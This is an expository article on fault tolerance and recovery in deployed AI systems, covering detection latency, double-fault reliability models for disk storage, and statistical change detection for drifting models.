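# Detection latency and recovery in deployed AI systems: can an undetected failure followed by a second one become unrecoverable?

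## Detection latency, repair time and what it means to recover

Fault tolerance is the branch of engineering that keeps a system working when some of its components fail. Most of its methods use spares and copies. For example, a second disk holds the same records as the first, or a second engine keeps an aircraft flying after the first has stopped. Until someone discovers and repairs the first failure, the system has no backup if the spare fails too. Detection latency is the time from when a fault starts to do damage until someone or something notices it. Repair time runs from then until the fault is corrected. The total time to recover is the sum of the two, and a second fault during that time can destroy whatever the recovery depends on.

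Engineers developed these ideas for memory chips, disks and aircraft. Deployed AI systems, meaning trained models in regular use, raise a similar worry, because a model can give steadily worse answers for weeks while the software around it runs normally. Whether an undetected failure followed by a second one could make such a system unrecoverable depends largely on how the terms are defined, and engineers use several of them in more than one way.

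### Fault, error and failure

Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009), in *Principles of Computer System Design*, use a car tyre to help explain the difference between faults, errors and failures. A weak spot in the casing is a fault, a defect that could cause trouble even if it never does. In a computer, a fault that becomes active produces errors, which are wrong values in data or control signals. A failure occurs when nothing catches the errors and a component does not deliver the result it should.

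What counts as a failure depends on where we draw the system's boundary. A flat tyre is a failure of the tyre but only a fault in the journey. If the driver fits the spare and still arrives on time, one part of the system has masked a fault in another, and the person waiting notices nothing unusual. In the same way, a model's wrong answer is a fault in the larger organisation that uses the model, and a clerk who quietly corrects the answer masks it.

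The word "latent" is used in two senses. For Saltzer and Kaashoek, a latent fault is one that is not currently affecting anything. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call such a fault "dormant" and keep "latent" for errors that are present but undetected. Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, apply "latent" to faults that go unnoticed for a significant time, such as a decayed patch of disk that nobody has tried to read. Likewise, the entry for *latent fault* (2024) in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's vocabulary, gives "undetected fault" as the preferred synonym. The second sense is more useful for questions of recovery, since the danger comes from not knowing about the fault. From here on, a latent fault is one that is present but undetected,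 whether it is harmless so far or already doing damage.

### A stuck bit and a cosmic ray

How long a fault goes unnoticed matters even when the system is coping. Saltzer and Kaashoek explain that many protective mechanisms can cope with only a small, fixed number of errors at a time, often just one. If detection takes long enough, a second error can occur before the first is dealt with, and a mechanism that would have handled either alone may fail when both are present.

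Their example is a memory chip with a manufacturing defect that leaves one bit stuck at zero. The bit is wrong only when the data stored there should be a one. The memory module can correct that error because it contains an error-correcting code, which consists of extra bits, calculated from the data, that a circuit uses to find the wrong bit and flip it back. Then a cosmic ray flips another bit in the same chip. The code could have corrected either error alone, but if it corrects only single errors, the two together may cause the module to output wrong data.

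A small code from the same chapter is enough to follow this bit by bit. It stores four data bits (numbers 7, 6, 5 and 3) alongside three check bits (4, 2 and 1), which it calculates as follows, where ⊕ gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1 and otherwise 0:

P1 = P7 ⊕ P5 ⊕ P3
P2 = P7 ⊕ P6 ⊕ P3
P4 = P7 ⊕ P6 ⊕ P5

When the data is read, the circuit recalculates the three checks and marks a 1 for each that disagrees with the stored value. In the order P4, P2, P1, the marks form a binary number that gives the position of the wrong bit. In this example, the data is 1010, bit 5 is stuck, and the cosmic ray hits bit 3.

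| Condition of the memory | Stored bits, 7 to 1 | Disagreements (P4 P2 P1) | Bit the circuit flips | Data read out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1010010 | 000 | none | 1010 |
| Bit 5 stuck at zero | 1000010 | 101, or five | 5 | 1010 |
| Bit 5 stuck, and a cosmic ray flips bit 3 | 1000110 | 110, or six | 6 | 1101 |

In the last row, the circuit flips bit 6, which was correct. Three of the four data bits are now wrong, but the altered word passes all three checks, so the error can't be detected from the word itself. A technician who suspects the module and tests it by writing new data and reading it back will probably find nothing, because the new data overwrites the bit that the cosmic ray flipped and the code goes back to correcting the stuck bit.

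In one sense the circuit detected the stuck bit every time it corrected it, but it did not report the fault. For the purposes of recovery, a fault counts as detected only when someone or something able to start a repair is notified. Saltzer and Kaashoek therefore want every fault-tolerant module to report the errors it masks, because otherwise permanent faults accumulate while the output still looks correct. Avižienis and colleagues also warn that masking can conceal "a possibly progressive and eventually fatal loss of protective redundancy".

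Saltzer and Kaashoek go further and say that fault-tolerant systems usually fail because failures accumulate unnoticed until they exceed what would otherwise have been an adequate margin. They are generalising from engineering practice and give no figures, but their explanation is plausible. It is hard to get people to put effort into checking something that seems to be working.

Long latency can also cause harm without a second fault. An unchecked error can spread into correct data, and Saltzer and Kaashoek note that this can make the original error harder, or impossible, to correct. This differs from a double fault, in which a second fault arrives while the first is still uncorrected, because an error needs only time to spread.

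### Silent degradation in a model

Software does not wear out as a disk does, but Saltzer and Kaashoek call it potentially wishful thinking to expect a correct program to stay correct. Two reasons they give are that software is hard to make correct in the first place and that its requirements and surroundings change after installation. A trained model is especially exposed to such changes because it is fitted to past data. Data drift is a change over time in the inputs a model receives, or in how those inputs relate to the correct answers.

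Suppose a bank uses a model to flag card payments that look fraudulent. The model learned from last year's cases, in which thieves tended to make a few large purchases at unfamiliar shops. This year they switch to many small purchases at ordinary shops. The model still returns a score for every payment, on time and in the right format. More fraud gets through, but the bank learns that a payment was fraudulent only when the customer disputes it, perhaps weeks later.

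Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of failure "unsignaled" because the service is wrong and no warning accompanies it. They also observe that a service can meet its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, so deciding whether a failure has occurred takes judgement. Both points apply to the bank's model. The numbers inside it haven't changed, but the model no longer matches the world. Because the match worsened gradually, there may be no particular day on which the model failed.

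### Where the clock starts

Suppose the bank also keeps an older set of hand-written rules as a fallback, meaning whatever takes over or is restored when the main system fails. For simplicity, assume the change in fraud happens on a single day.

| Day | Event | Clock started by the fault | Clock started by the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Thieves change their methods and the model begins to miss fraud | 0 days | not running |
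| 30 | A software update breaks the hand-written rules, and nobody notices | 30 days | not running |
| 40 | An analyst spots the rise in disputed payments and raises the alarm | 40 days | 0 days |
| 42 | Engineers put a retrained model into service | 42 days | 2 days |

If the bank's recovery target is three days from the alarm, it has met the target with a day to spare. But it has also run a faulty model for 42 days, the last 12 without a working fallback. The second fault came ten days before the alarm, so faster repair could not have prevented it.

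Most formal definitions of restoration time include the period before the failure is detected. Electropedia's *time to restoration* (2015) begins at the instant of failure, and Electropedia has a separate term, *fault detection time*, for the part before anyone notices. IADC Lexicon's *Mean Time to Restoration*, a drilling-industry glossary entry reproduced from an international technical report on safety systems, adds up the time to detect a failure, the wait before repair starts, the repair itself and the time before the component is ready to return to operation. Detection may take up most of the down time for hidden failures, according to the companion entry, IADC Lexicon's *Mean Fault Detection Time*. Software operations teams use a similar sum. O'Reilly's *Using Incident Metrics to Improve SRE at Scale* adds the times to detect a problem, engage a responder and fix it.

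Organisations can mean different things by *mean time to repair* (MTTR). SNIA's storage industry dictionary includes the time taken to notice the failure, whereas repair time as used here starts only after the failure has been noticed.

According to a note in the electrotechnical definition, the interval starts at detection if nobody can establish when the failure occurred. This is sensible for record-keeping, because a record needs some starting point. But for a model that drifts gradually, the rule sets the detection latency to zero in exactly the cases where the latency is likely to be long.

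Some targets are measured from an even later point. OpenAI's *Control Room*, a system for stopping models across the company's research infrastructure, halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The 35 seconds do not include the time a problem might run before anyone makes that decision, which depends on OpenAI's separate monitoring systems.

### Four things that may or may not come back

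"Recovered" is also ambiguous because a single incident can damage several things that are not all restored at the same time. Saltzer and Kaashoek mention a payroll operator who runs the weekly program twice by mistake. The operator shreds the extra cheques, so nobody receives double pay, but the year's tax totals in the database are probably still wrong. They also imagine a scientist who publishes a sum that a faulty circuit calculated. Replacing the circuit does not correct the paper, and a reader may act on the wrong number.

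Whether a deployed AI system has recovered depends on four things. The first is the service, which in the bank's case means that a person or program is screening payments properly again. Service is often the easiest of the four to restore, because a person or a cruder program may be able to stand in. It can also return before the fault is fixed. Avižienis and colleagues note that engineers usually correct design and programming faults offline, after the service is back.

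If the model's own file is damaged, a recovery point (a saved state such as a backup or an earlier version) can restore it exactly. Drift is less like a disk failure, where a good copy contains what the owner wanted back. Restoring an intact copy of last year's fraud model does not make it any better at detecting this year's fraud.

The data has to be repaired separately. If the bank recorded as honest every payment that the model passed, the fraudulent ones stay mislabelled after a better model arrives, and those records may be used to train the next one. Correcting them requires independent evidence of fraud, such as customers' disputes.

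Finally, there are the effects in the world. Thieves have spent money, and some honest customers may have had their cards refused. The bank can compensate people, but it cannot undo these events by restoring a backup. "Unrecoverable" means that no intact way of restoring something remains, so the word conveys little unless the writer specifies what cannot be restored.

### What the double-fault pattern requires

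Baker and colleagues describe the pattern most clearly, for data held in two copies. If one copy develops a fault and the other fails before anyone repairs the first, the data is lost. They call the time between the first fault and its repair the window of vulnerability. This window equals the repair time if the fault is detected immediately, or the detection latency plus the repair time if the fault is latent.

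In an AI system, a window opens only if the first fault stays uncorrected and leaves the system depending on something else. A slight loss of accuracy that nobody needs to recover from does not open one. The first fault can also be outside the model. Saltzer and Kaashoek warn that components used only in emergencies tend to decay unnoticed until something else fails, which leaves two failures to deal with. If the bank's rules had broken a year before the fraud changed, the window would have opened when the rules broke, and the drift would have been the second fault.

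To make the first failure unrecoverable, a second fault has to occur within the window and damage the means of recovery. If the model drifts further while the rules still work, losses grow but the system can still recover. The probability of a second fault depends on its rate, the length of the window, and whether the two faults share a cause.

Finally, the second fault has to be able to disable the fallback, with no other working fallback left. The bank suffered a double fault, since its rules were broken when it needed them, but it recovered the service because its engineers could train a new model from the disputed payments. If the same update had also erased those records, the engineers could not have trained that model, and the bank might have needed people to check payments by hand. Some of the money stolen in the first 40 days may be gone for good regardless of the fallback's condition,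 because one fault and enough time were sufficient to cause that loss.

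## Reliability models: how a hidden fault lets a second one defeat recovery

Disk storage engineers have estimated the risk of double faults for decades, partly because they run large fleets of similar disks and can count failures. They base their estimates on how often faults occur and how long each one leaves the system exposed, then correct for faults that share a cause.

### A calculation for two copies

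Baker and colleagues start with data held in two copies and distinguish latent faults from visible ones, which someone notices at once, as when a whole disk stops responding. Four averages describe the system:

- V is the mean time until a visible fault.
- L is the mean time until a latent fault.
- D is the mean detection latency of a latent fault.
- R is the mean repair time. (The paper lets this differ between the two kinds of fault, but one value is enough for its example.)

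These models assume that faults are memoryless, so a disk is equally likely to fail in the next hour however long it has been running. If a component has a mean time to failure of M, the chance that it fails within a time t is 1 − e^(−t/M). When t is much shorter than M, this is approximately t/M. For example, a component that fails every 1,000 days on average has about a 1% chance of failing in any ten-day period.

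Suppose one copy suffers a visible fault. The window of vulnerability lasts for the repair time, R, during which the other copy could develop a visible fault, with probability R/V, or a latent one, with probability R/L. Either fault would leave no good copy. If the initial fault is latent, the window lasts for D + R, and the two probabilities become (D + R)/V and (D + R)/L.

Visible faults open windows at a rate of 1/V, and latent faults at a rate of 1/L. To get the rate at which the system loses data, we multiply each of these by the chance that the other copy fails before the window closes, and add the results:

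rate of loss = (1/V) × (R/V + R/L) + (1/L) × ((D + R)/V + (D + R)/L)

The mean time to data loss is one divided by this rate. To allow for faults that share a cause, Baker and colleagues multiply the mean time by a correlation factor, α, which is 1 if faults are independent and smaller if they are linked. With α = 0.1, the second fault follows the first ten times sooner, on average, than if the faults were independent. They admit that this vastly simplifies how faults are linked in practice.

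If latent faults are much more common than visible ones, only the last term of the sum matters and the formula becomes much simpler:

mean time to data loss ≈ α × L² / (D + R)

L is squared because a loss requires two latent faults, with the second occurring before the first is repaired. D and R appear only as a sum, so each hour the fault goes undetected adds as much risk as each hour spent repairing it.

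The formula holds only while the window is short compared with the time between faults. As D grows, the chance of a second fault approaches certainty and the approximation fails. The formula also leaves out undetectable faults, for which D has no finite value.

### Thirty-two years or six thousand

Baker and colleagues apply the model to a Seagate Cheetah, an enterprise disk of the time. Visible faults occur every 1.4 million hours on average, and a repair takes 20 minutes. Following earlier work, they assume that latent faults are five times as common, so L is 280,000 hours, or 32 years.

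| Audits of the copies | Correlation factor | Mean time to data loss | Chance of loss within 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not used | 32 years | 79% |
| Three a year | 1 (independent) | 6,129 years | 0.8% |
| Three a year | 0.1 | 613 years | 7.8% |

The 32 years in the top row is L. With no audits, the approximation is too pessimistic because it treats the data as lost as soon as a latent fault occurs, although the other copy still has to fail. The 6,129 years is a little optimistic because it ignores visible faults, and the full formula gives about 5,100. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly 200, so neither correction changes the conclusion much.

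Almost all of the window is detection latency. With three audits a year, a latent fault goes undetected for 1,460 hours on average, and repair then takes 20 minutes. Doubling the speed of repair would shorten this two-month window by ten minutes. Monthly audits would cut it to about a quarter and quadruple the mean time to data loss.

Latent faults can matter even when they are rare. In another example, Baker and colleagues make them ten times rarer than visible faults, set α to 0.1 and assume that nobody looks for them. They get a mean time to loss of 160 years and a 27% chance of loss in 50 years. The risk looks roughly ten times too high, because they set the chance of a second fault to one and then multiply it by ten for correlation. Leaving it at one gives about 1,600 years and 3%. Latent faults still matter after this correction, since the same formula would give more than 60 million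 years with visible faults alone.

The least certain number is α. Baker and colleagues take 0.1 from earlier work on disk arrays and call it conservative, since the true value could lie anywhere from 1 down to about two in a million. One example they give of what could make it very low is a bug in the recovery software, which is most likely to cause a fault during a recovery. In a version of the model where detection is immediate, each extra copy multiplies the mean time to data loss by α × V/R. For this disk, that factor is about four million if the copies are independent (α = 1) and only ten at the bottom of the range.

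### What an audit does, and what it can break

An audit here means reading every copy and checking it against another copy or against a checksum, a short number calculated from the data that almost always changes if the data does. If a fault is equally likely to occur at any moment between two audits, the mean detection latency is half the interval between them. With three audits a year, the interval is four months and the mean detection latency is two months.

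The rule assumes that an audit catches every fault, which Baker and colleagues call unrealistic. If each audit had only a 50% chance of catching a given fault, the mean detection latency would be one and a half intervals, three times as long as the rule gives. A check can also be broken without anyone knowing. Saltzer and Kaashoek describe the Alto 2, a workstation that Xerox researchers designed in 1975. Its memory hardly ever reported an error. About two years later, someone discovered that neither error detection nor error correction was working in one quadrant of each memory card, so errors there could not have been reported.

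Audits can also cause faults. Reading a disk or tape causes some wear. Tapes in a vault are at particular risk because staff have to fetch, mount and return them, and careless handling can damage several at once. If an automatic repair program has a bug, it can write bad data over a known fault, turning a visible fault into a latent one. Even so, Baker and colleagues firmly favour frequent audits for online copies.

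Some field evidence suggests that reading a disk does little damage. Schroeder, Damouras and Gill, in *Understanding latent sector errors and how to protect against them*, looked at two years of data from five Google clusters, each with more than 50,000 disks. The number of reads or writes did not correlate with the number of unreadable spots a disk developed in any of the clusters. They still hesitated to assume that more frequent checking has no effect.

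Saltzer and Kaashoek are less keen on testing as a remedy for components that sit idle until an emergency. They call it "a band-aid that rarely works well" and would rather keep such components in regular use, where someone is likely to notice a failure immediately. This objection is perhaps stronger for software than for disks, because a checksum can show that a stored file is intact but not that an unused recovery procedure still works after changes to the system around it.

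### The same arithmetic for a model and its fallback

The same calculation applies to a deployed AI system if we replace the two copies of the data with a model and its fallback. In an example with invented numbers, a company's fallback breaks at random, once a year on average, but is working on the day the model develops a fault. Engineers take one day to repair that fault once someone notices it.

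| When someone notices the model's fault | Window of vulnerability | Chance that the fallback breaks in the window | The same with a correlation factor of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 1 day | 0.27% | 2.7% |
| After 30 days | 31 days | 8.1% | 57% |

Leaving a fault undetected for thirty days raises the chance of a double fault about thirtyfold. Repairing the model in half a day instead of a full day would lower that chance only from 8.1% to 8.0%.

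The fallback may not work on the day the model goes wrong. Suppose that the fallback's failures are also hidden, and that the company finds them only by testing it every 90 days and fixes them immediately. Then on any given day there is about an 11% chance that the fallback is already broken. Noticing the model's fault immediately does not reduce this chance, but testing the fallback every week would reduce it to about 1%. The company therefore needs to consider detection latency for both the model and the fallback, and the fallback's may be easier to forget.

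As with the bank's fraud model, a double fault here need not be permanent, because the service returns once engineers repair either the model or the fallback. The 8.1% is the chance of an interruption or a longer period of wrong answers. It becomes the chance of permanent loss only if the part that fails is the last clean copy of something the company cannot rebuild.

### Four assumptions behind 3,650 years

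Saltzer and Kaashoek work through a similar calculation for data on three disks, then explain why nobody should trust the result. In their example, a component called a voter compares the three outputs and accepts whatever at least two of them agree on. Each disk lasts five years on average, and replacing a failed one takes ten hours.

Any of the three disks can fail, so a failure occurs on average every five years divided by three, or 20 months. Two disks remain, and the data is in danger if either fails in the next ten hours. The chance of that is about 2 × 10 hours divided by five years, or one in 2,190. The system should therefore go through about 2,190 first failures before one becomes a double fault, which would take 3,650 years on average.

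The voter detects a bad disk immediately, so this estimate includes no detection latency. If each failure went undetected for 30 days before the ten-hour repair, the same formula would give 50 years.

Without repair, the copies would not lengthen the average life. Saltzer and Kaashoek show this with an aeroplane that has three engines and needs two of them to fly. If each engine runs for 6,000 hours on average, a second engine fails after an average of 5,000 hours, so the aeroplane does worse than a single engine would. If a mechanic could replace a failed engine in mid-air within an hour, the average would rise to six million hours. The very long average lives in this field come from prompt repair, which can't begin until someone notices the fault.

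Saltzer and Kaashoek then list four assumptions behind the 3,650 years that are probably false.

The estimate assumes that the disks fail independently. Real disks may share a manufacturing defect, or be in the same room when an earthquake hits. An earthquake that destroys all three probably happens more often than once in 3,650 years, so this alone could make the estimate worthless.

It also assumes that failures are memoryless, meaning that a component's chance of failing doesn't depend on its age. In practice, disks fail more often when they are very new or very old. If one disk wears out after several years, the others are probably the same age, and the replacement is least reliable in its first few weeks. AI models that drift would also break this assumption, because the world has had more time to change since an older model was trained.

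Repair is also assumed to be memoryless, but a warehouse that has run out of spare disks today will probably still have none tomorrow. The ten-hour average includes a few very long waits, and a second failure is most likely to occur during one of them.

Finally, the estimate assumes flawless repair, but a technician may pull out the wrong disk or forget to copy the data to the new one. Similarly, an engineer might restore the wrong earlier version of a model during an incident.

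Their example of a crashing computer shows that an average can be badly misleading when these assumptions fail. The hardware crashes every two weeks on average and the software every six, so the operator buys hardware that never fails and expects a crash every six weeks. Instead, the machine crashes every two and a half weeks. A software bug always crashes it 420 hours after a restart, and the frequent hardware crashes had been restarting it before then.

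### Errors on real disks

Field data can test the independence assumption. *An Analysis of Latent Sector Errors in Disk Drives* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2007) examined 1.53 million disks used by customers of the storage company NetApp. A latent sector error occurs when a sector, a small block of a disk, becomes unreadable without anyone knowing. Over 32 months, 3.45% of the disks developed at least one. Scrubs, which check a whole disk in the background, found more than 60% of the errors before users' programs ran into them.

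Bairavasundaram and colleagues found that these errors tend to occur close together, both on the disk and in time, so they are not independent. Schroeder and colleagues studied about 47,000 of the disks that had developed errors. On 55–85% of them, depending on the disk model, all the errors in the year after the first one occurred within a single two-week period. A Poisson process, the usual model for events that arrive independently at a steady rate, fitted the counts poorly. A Pareto distribution, which allows for a few disks with very many errors, fitted much better.

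This clustering can defeat redundancy. Schroeder and colleagues simulated a scheme that adds one spare sector to each group of sectors on a disk, so the disk can rebuild any one sector in a group but not two. With groups of a practical size, about a quarter of the disks that had errors had at least one group with two or more errors. In more than 90% of those groups, the system had detected the first two errors within the same two-week scrub interval. Schroeder and colleagues conclude that a single event, such as a scratch, probably caused both.

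If so, more frequent scrubs would not have saved most of those groups, because there was hardly any time between the two errors to make a repair. But the timing is uncertain, because the records show when a scrub or a program detected each error, which could be up to two weeks after it occurred. Two errors found on the same day might have occurred together or ten days apart. However, the errors were also close together on the disk, which makes a shared cause more plausible.

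Field data also contradicted earlier researchers' prediction that a low-overhead way of arranging spare sectors would protect data almost as well as the strongest codes available. On the NetApp disks, this scheme was clearly weaker, by a factor of about ten when the groups were large. The researchers had used the wrong model of random errors, assuming that separate bursts were independent and that long bursts were very rare.

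One advantage of clustering is that one error gives a clue to where the others are. Schroeder and colleagues tested a scrub that samples every region of a disk in turn instead of reading from one end to the other, and searches a region thoroughly once it finds an error there. For scrubs every one or two weeks, this cut the mean detection latency by 10–20% without scrubbing more often. The gain shrank to 2–5% when they scattered the errors randomly in time. How quickly an audit finds a fault can therefore depend on where it looks first as well as how often it runs.

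### Double failures in simulation

*Reliability Model and Assessment of Redundant Arrays of Inexpensive Disks (RAID)* (Elerath, 2007) compares the industry's standard formula with a simulation that includes latent defects. The simulated system is a group of eight disks that stores enough extra data to rebuild any one of them. To rebuild a failed disk, the system must read the other seven, and it loses data if any of them has an unreadable spot. A latent defect followed by the failure of another disk is therefore a double fault.

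The simulation draws random times for disk failures, repairs, new defects and scrubs, and follows each group for ten years. On average, a disk fails about every 460,000 hours and develops a latent defect about once a year.

| Method | Double failures per 1,000 groups in ten years |
|---|---|
| Standard formula, which ignores latent defects | 0.27 |
| Simulation without latent defects | 0.26 |
| Simulation with latent defects and no scrubbing | over 1,430 |
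| Simulation with latent defects and a scrub about every two weeks | just over 280 |

The simulation without scrubbing gives about 5,000 times as many double failures as the formula. Even with a scrub every two weeks, it gives about 1,000 times as many.

Elerath's results suggest that leaving out latent defects makes a model less accurate than assuming a constant failure rate does, though the thesis calls the constant rate the greatest fallacy of earlier models. When Elerath left out latent defects and changed only how failures and repairs were distributed over time, the number of double failures stayed between 0.16 and 0.37. Adding latent defects raised it to more than a thousand.

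Rough arithmetic with the same inputs shows why. A thousand groups of eight disks should have about 1,500 whole-disk failures in ten years. Without scrubbing, almost every group soon has a defect somewhere, so almost every disk failure loses some data. With a scrub every two weeks, a defect lasts about 300 hours, so a given disk has one about 3% of the time. When a disk fails, the chance that at least one of the seven surviving disks has a defect is therefore roughly one in five. The scrubbed simulation also uses a failure rate that rises with age, which lowers the expected number of disk failures to about 1,240. A fifth of those would be about 250 data losses, compared with 280 in the simulation. Multiplying failure rates by the time each fault lasts therefore works reasonably well here, as long as the hidden faults are included.

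Elerath also compared the simulation with NetApp's records for two families of disk and two sizes of group, and reports a good match.

### Is the mean time to data loss worth calculating?

Greenan, Plank and Wylie argue in *Mean time to meaningless* that the storage industry should abandon mean time to data loss. The measure is an average over an unlimited future, whereas a real system is in use for perhaps ten years. They mention an archive with an estimated mean of 1,400 years, but its owner can learn very little from that figure about the chance of losing data in the next ten.

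Two kinds of system can both have a mean time to data loss of 1,000 years but very different risks of losing data early. Suppose the first kind loses data at a constant rate, so its chance of a loss in the first ten years is 1%. Half of the second kind fail within a year because of a manufacturing defect, and the rest last for about 2,000 years, so the chance of a loss in the first ten years is 50%.

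Greenan and colleagues also criticise the memoryless models behind the figure. In these models, repairing one disk makes every other disk as good as new, which is too optimistic. Other errors make the models too pessimistic. When another disk fails during a rebuild, the models don't account for how much of the rebuild is already complete. Suppose a system can survive the loss of two disks, and it has rebuilt 90% of the first when the second fails. An unreadable sector then does harm only if it falls in the remaining 10%, but the model counts it as a loss wherever it is. Formulas differ even for two disks, the simplest case. The standard formula that Greenan and colleagues quote gives a time half as long as Baker and colleagues' formula does, because it accounts for either disk failing first.

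They would replace the mean with the expected amount of data lost per terabyte over a stated period, which they calculate by simulation. In their example, another group of eight disks with regular scrubs has a mean time to data loss of 37.6 years, which sounds safe for a system that will be used for ten. The simulation gives 183 double failures per 1,000 groups in those ten years, a much more useful number for a buyer. The mean was not wildly wrong, since at a constant rate it implies about 266 losses per 1,000 groups in ten years, about 45% more than the simulation gives. The formula for this mean included latent errors, unlike the one Elerath tested.

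Greenan and colleagues accept that the mean may still be useful for quick comparisons. On that basis, Baker and colleagues' finding that audits make loss far less likely is much better supported than their figure of 6,129 years, which is not a forecast. The finding compares two figures for the same disks under the same assumptions, with only the window changed.

The objection applies only partly to the example of the model and its fallback, because 0.27% and 8.1% are chances over one day and 31 days, not averages over centuries. The rate of one breakdown a year is still invented. If the fallback broke once every five years instead, the chances would fall to about 0.05% and 1.7%, but the longer window would still be about 30 times as dangerous. The comparison is less robust if one event can break the model and the fallback together, because that adds the same risk to both figures and quicker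 detection doesn't prevent it.

Saltzer and Kaashoek warn that reliability calculations are only as good as the failure statistics behind them, which go out of date quickly in computing. Baker and colleagues had very little published data on latent faults, even for disks. Applying the formula to a deployed model brings an extra difficulty with D. A checksum shows immediately whether a file has changed, so more frequent audits always shorten the time to detection. But a model that has become slightly less accurate can pass several audits, because a monitor needs enough cases to distinguish drift from chance variation.

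## Statistical tests and experiments: how fast drift can be noticed

A model that handles a hundred cases a day and gets 5% of them wrong averages five errors a day, but chance produces two on some days and nine on others. If the error rate rises to 7%, the average day has seven errors, which is still within that range. Even with flawless software, it takes many cases to distinguish the rise from chance. Statisticians call this problem sequential change detection. Observations arrive one at a time, their distribution changes at an unknown moment, and the aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change without too many false alarms before it.

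### A running score

The standard method is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running score, W, and updates it with each observation x:

new W = max(0, old W + ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)))

Here f₀(x) and f₁(x) are the probabilities of the observation before and after the change. An alarm goes off when the score reaches a chosen threshold. The score can't fall below zero, so a long good record doesn't delay the alarm when a new fault appears.

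For a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7%, each wrong answer adds ln(0.07/0.05), or 0.336, to the score and each right answer subtracts 0.021, so about 16 right answers cancel one wrong answer. At an error rate of 5%, there are 19 right answers for each wrong one, so the score keeps falling back to zero. At 7%, there are only about 13, so the score rises.

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but delays detection. In *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021) simulate a measurement whose average moves from 0 to 0.1 after 500 readings, while single readings scatter with a standard deviation of 1. The shift is too small to see on a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detects it 60 readings after it happens, which would be two months at one reading a day. With a threshold of 1, CUSUM raises a false alarm at reading 112. According to *Sequential change-point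 detection* (2022), the delay grows only in proportion to the threshold, while the time between false alarms grows exponentially.

### The least possible delay

In 1971 Gary Lorden, a statistician, worked out roughly how well any method could do. Much of Lorden's early work on the problem came from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, according to Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*. Lorden judged a method by its average delay in the worst case, when the change follows the least helpful run of earlier data. If false alarms are very rare, the result is:

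least average delay ≈ ln(γ) / D

γ is the mean number of observations between false alarms when nothing has changed. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the distribution after the change from the distribution before it. It equals the average amount that each observation adds to the CUSUM sum once the change has happened. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. For an error rate that moves from p to q:

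D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains the formula intuitively. Each observation after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and the limit on false alarms requires the detector to collect ln(γ) units before it stops.

If the error rate rises from p = 0.05 to q = 0.07, D is about 0.0038. If the operator accepts one false alarm per 100,000 labelled cases (cases whose right answer is known), ln(γ) is 11.5. Detection then needs about 3,060 labelled cases, or about a month at 100 labels a day. By then the model has made about 60 more errors than it would have at the old rate.

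The formula is exact only in the limit of very rare false alarms, and it overstates the delay for a change this small. A threshold of 11.5 is much stricter than the operator asked for. Under a standard approximation, which treats the score as a continuous random walk, it would produce false alarms roughly 30 million cases apart. A threshold a little under 6 would meet the operator's limit of one false alarm per 100,000 cases, with an average delay of about 1,300 cases, or 13 days. The table compares the two estimates for the same limit on false alarms.

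| Error rate rises from 5% to | Divergence, D | Delay by the formula | Closer estimate for CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.0010 | 11,600 cases (116 days) | 3,600 cases (36 days) |
| 7% | 0.0038 | 3,060 cases (31 days) | 1,300 cases (13 days) |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 560 cases (6 days) | 310 cases (3 days) |

Halving the rise from two points to one makes the wait about three or four times as long on either estimate. The limit on false alarms affects the wait much less. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 600 cases in the 7% example.

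Even the lower figures are somewhat optimistic, because they assume that the operator knew the new error rate in advance and built it into the score. If the score is designed for 7% and the rate rises only to 6%, the score hardly climbs on average, and the alarm depends mostly on a chance run of errors. The calculation also treats cases as independent. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that successive interactions with a language model can depend on one another, and that their distribution may keep shifting after the first change.

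### When the error rate creeps up

If the error rate climbs steadily from 5% to 7% over 60 days instead of jumping, the score still tends to fall for the first 28 days because the rate is close to normal. Without chance fluctuations, the score would reach the stricter threshold of 11.5 on day 75, compared with day 31 after a sudden jump.

How long the fault went unnoticed depends on which day counts as its start. If it started when the error rate first rose above 5%, the detection latency is 75 days. If the operator can tolerate an error rate of 6%, the damage starts on day 30 and the latency is 45 days. If the fault started when the rate settled at 7%, the latency is 15 days.

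One solution is to choose a tolerance in advance. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a shift as harmful when it pushes a model's expected loss too far above its normal level, so detection latency can be measured from the moment the loss crosses that limit. That moment is hard to find in the records. With 700 cases a week, an error rate of 6% can be estimated only to within about two percentage points either way, which is too imprecise to identify the day the rate crossed the limit.

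### Detectors on the same streams

Experiments on artificial data show how detectors behave when the time of the change is known. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, ran several detectors on four kinds of stream, with ten random versions of each and 20,000 cases per stream. In two kinds, SEA and STAGGER, the rule linking inputs to correct answers changed halfway through. In the third only the inputs changed, and in the fourth nothing changed.

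| Detector | What it watches | False alarms | Missed changes | Delay when it detected a change, in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN | the model's errors, in windows of varying length | 18% | 60% on SEA | 56–5,320 |
| DDM | rises in the model's error rate | 65% | 5% | 21–660 |
| Page–Hinkley | a running sum similar to CUSUM | 13% | 5% | 90–690 |
| D3 | inputs only | 0% | every change of rule | 1,000 |
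| Oda's two-part monitor | inputs, and how they relate to answers | 0% | 0% | 500–1,650 |

Oda then tried to tune the detectors that monitor errors so that they gave no false alarms on unchanged streams. Page–Hinkley achieved this only at settings where it missed every SEA change, and DDM did not achieve it at any setting tried. The two-part monitor, which is Oda's own design, gave no false alarms in 40 runs on fairly simple artificial problems, but that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

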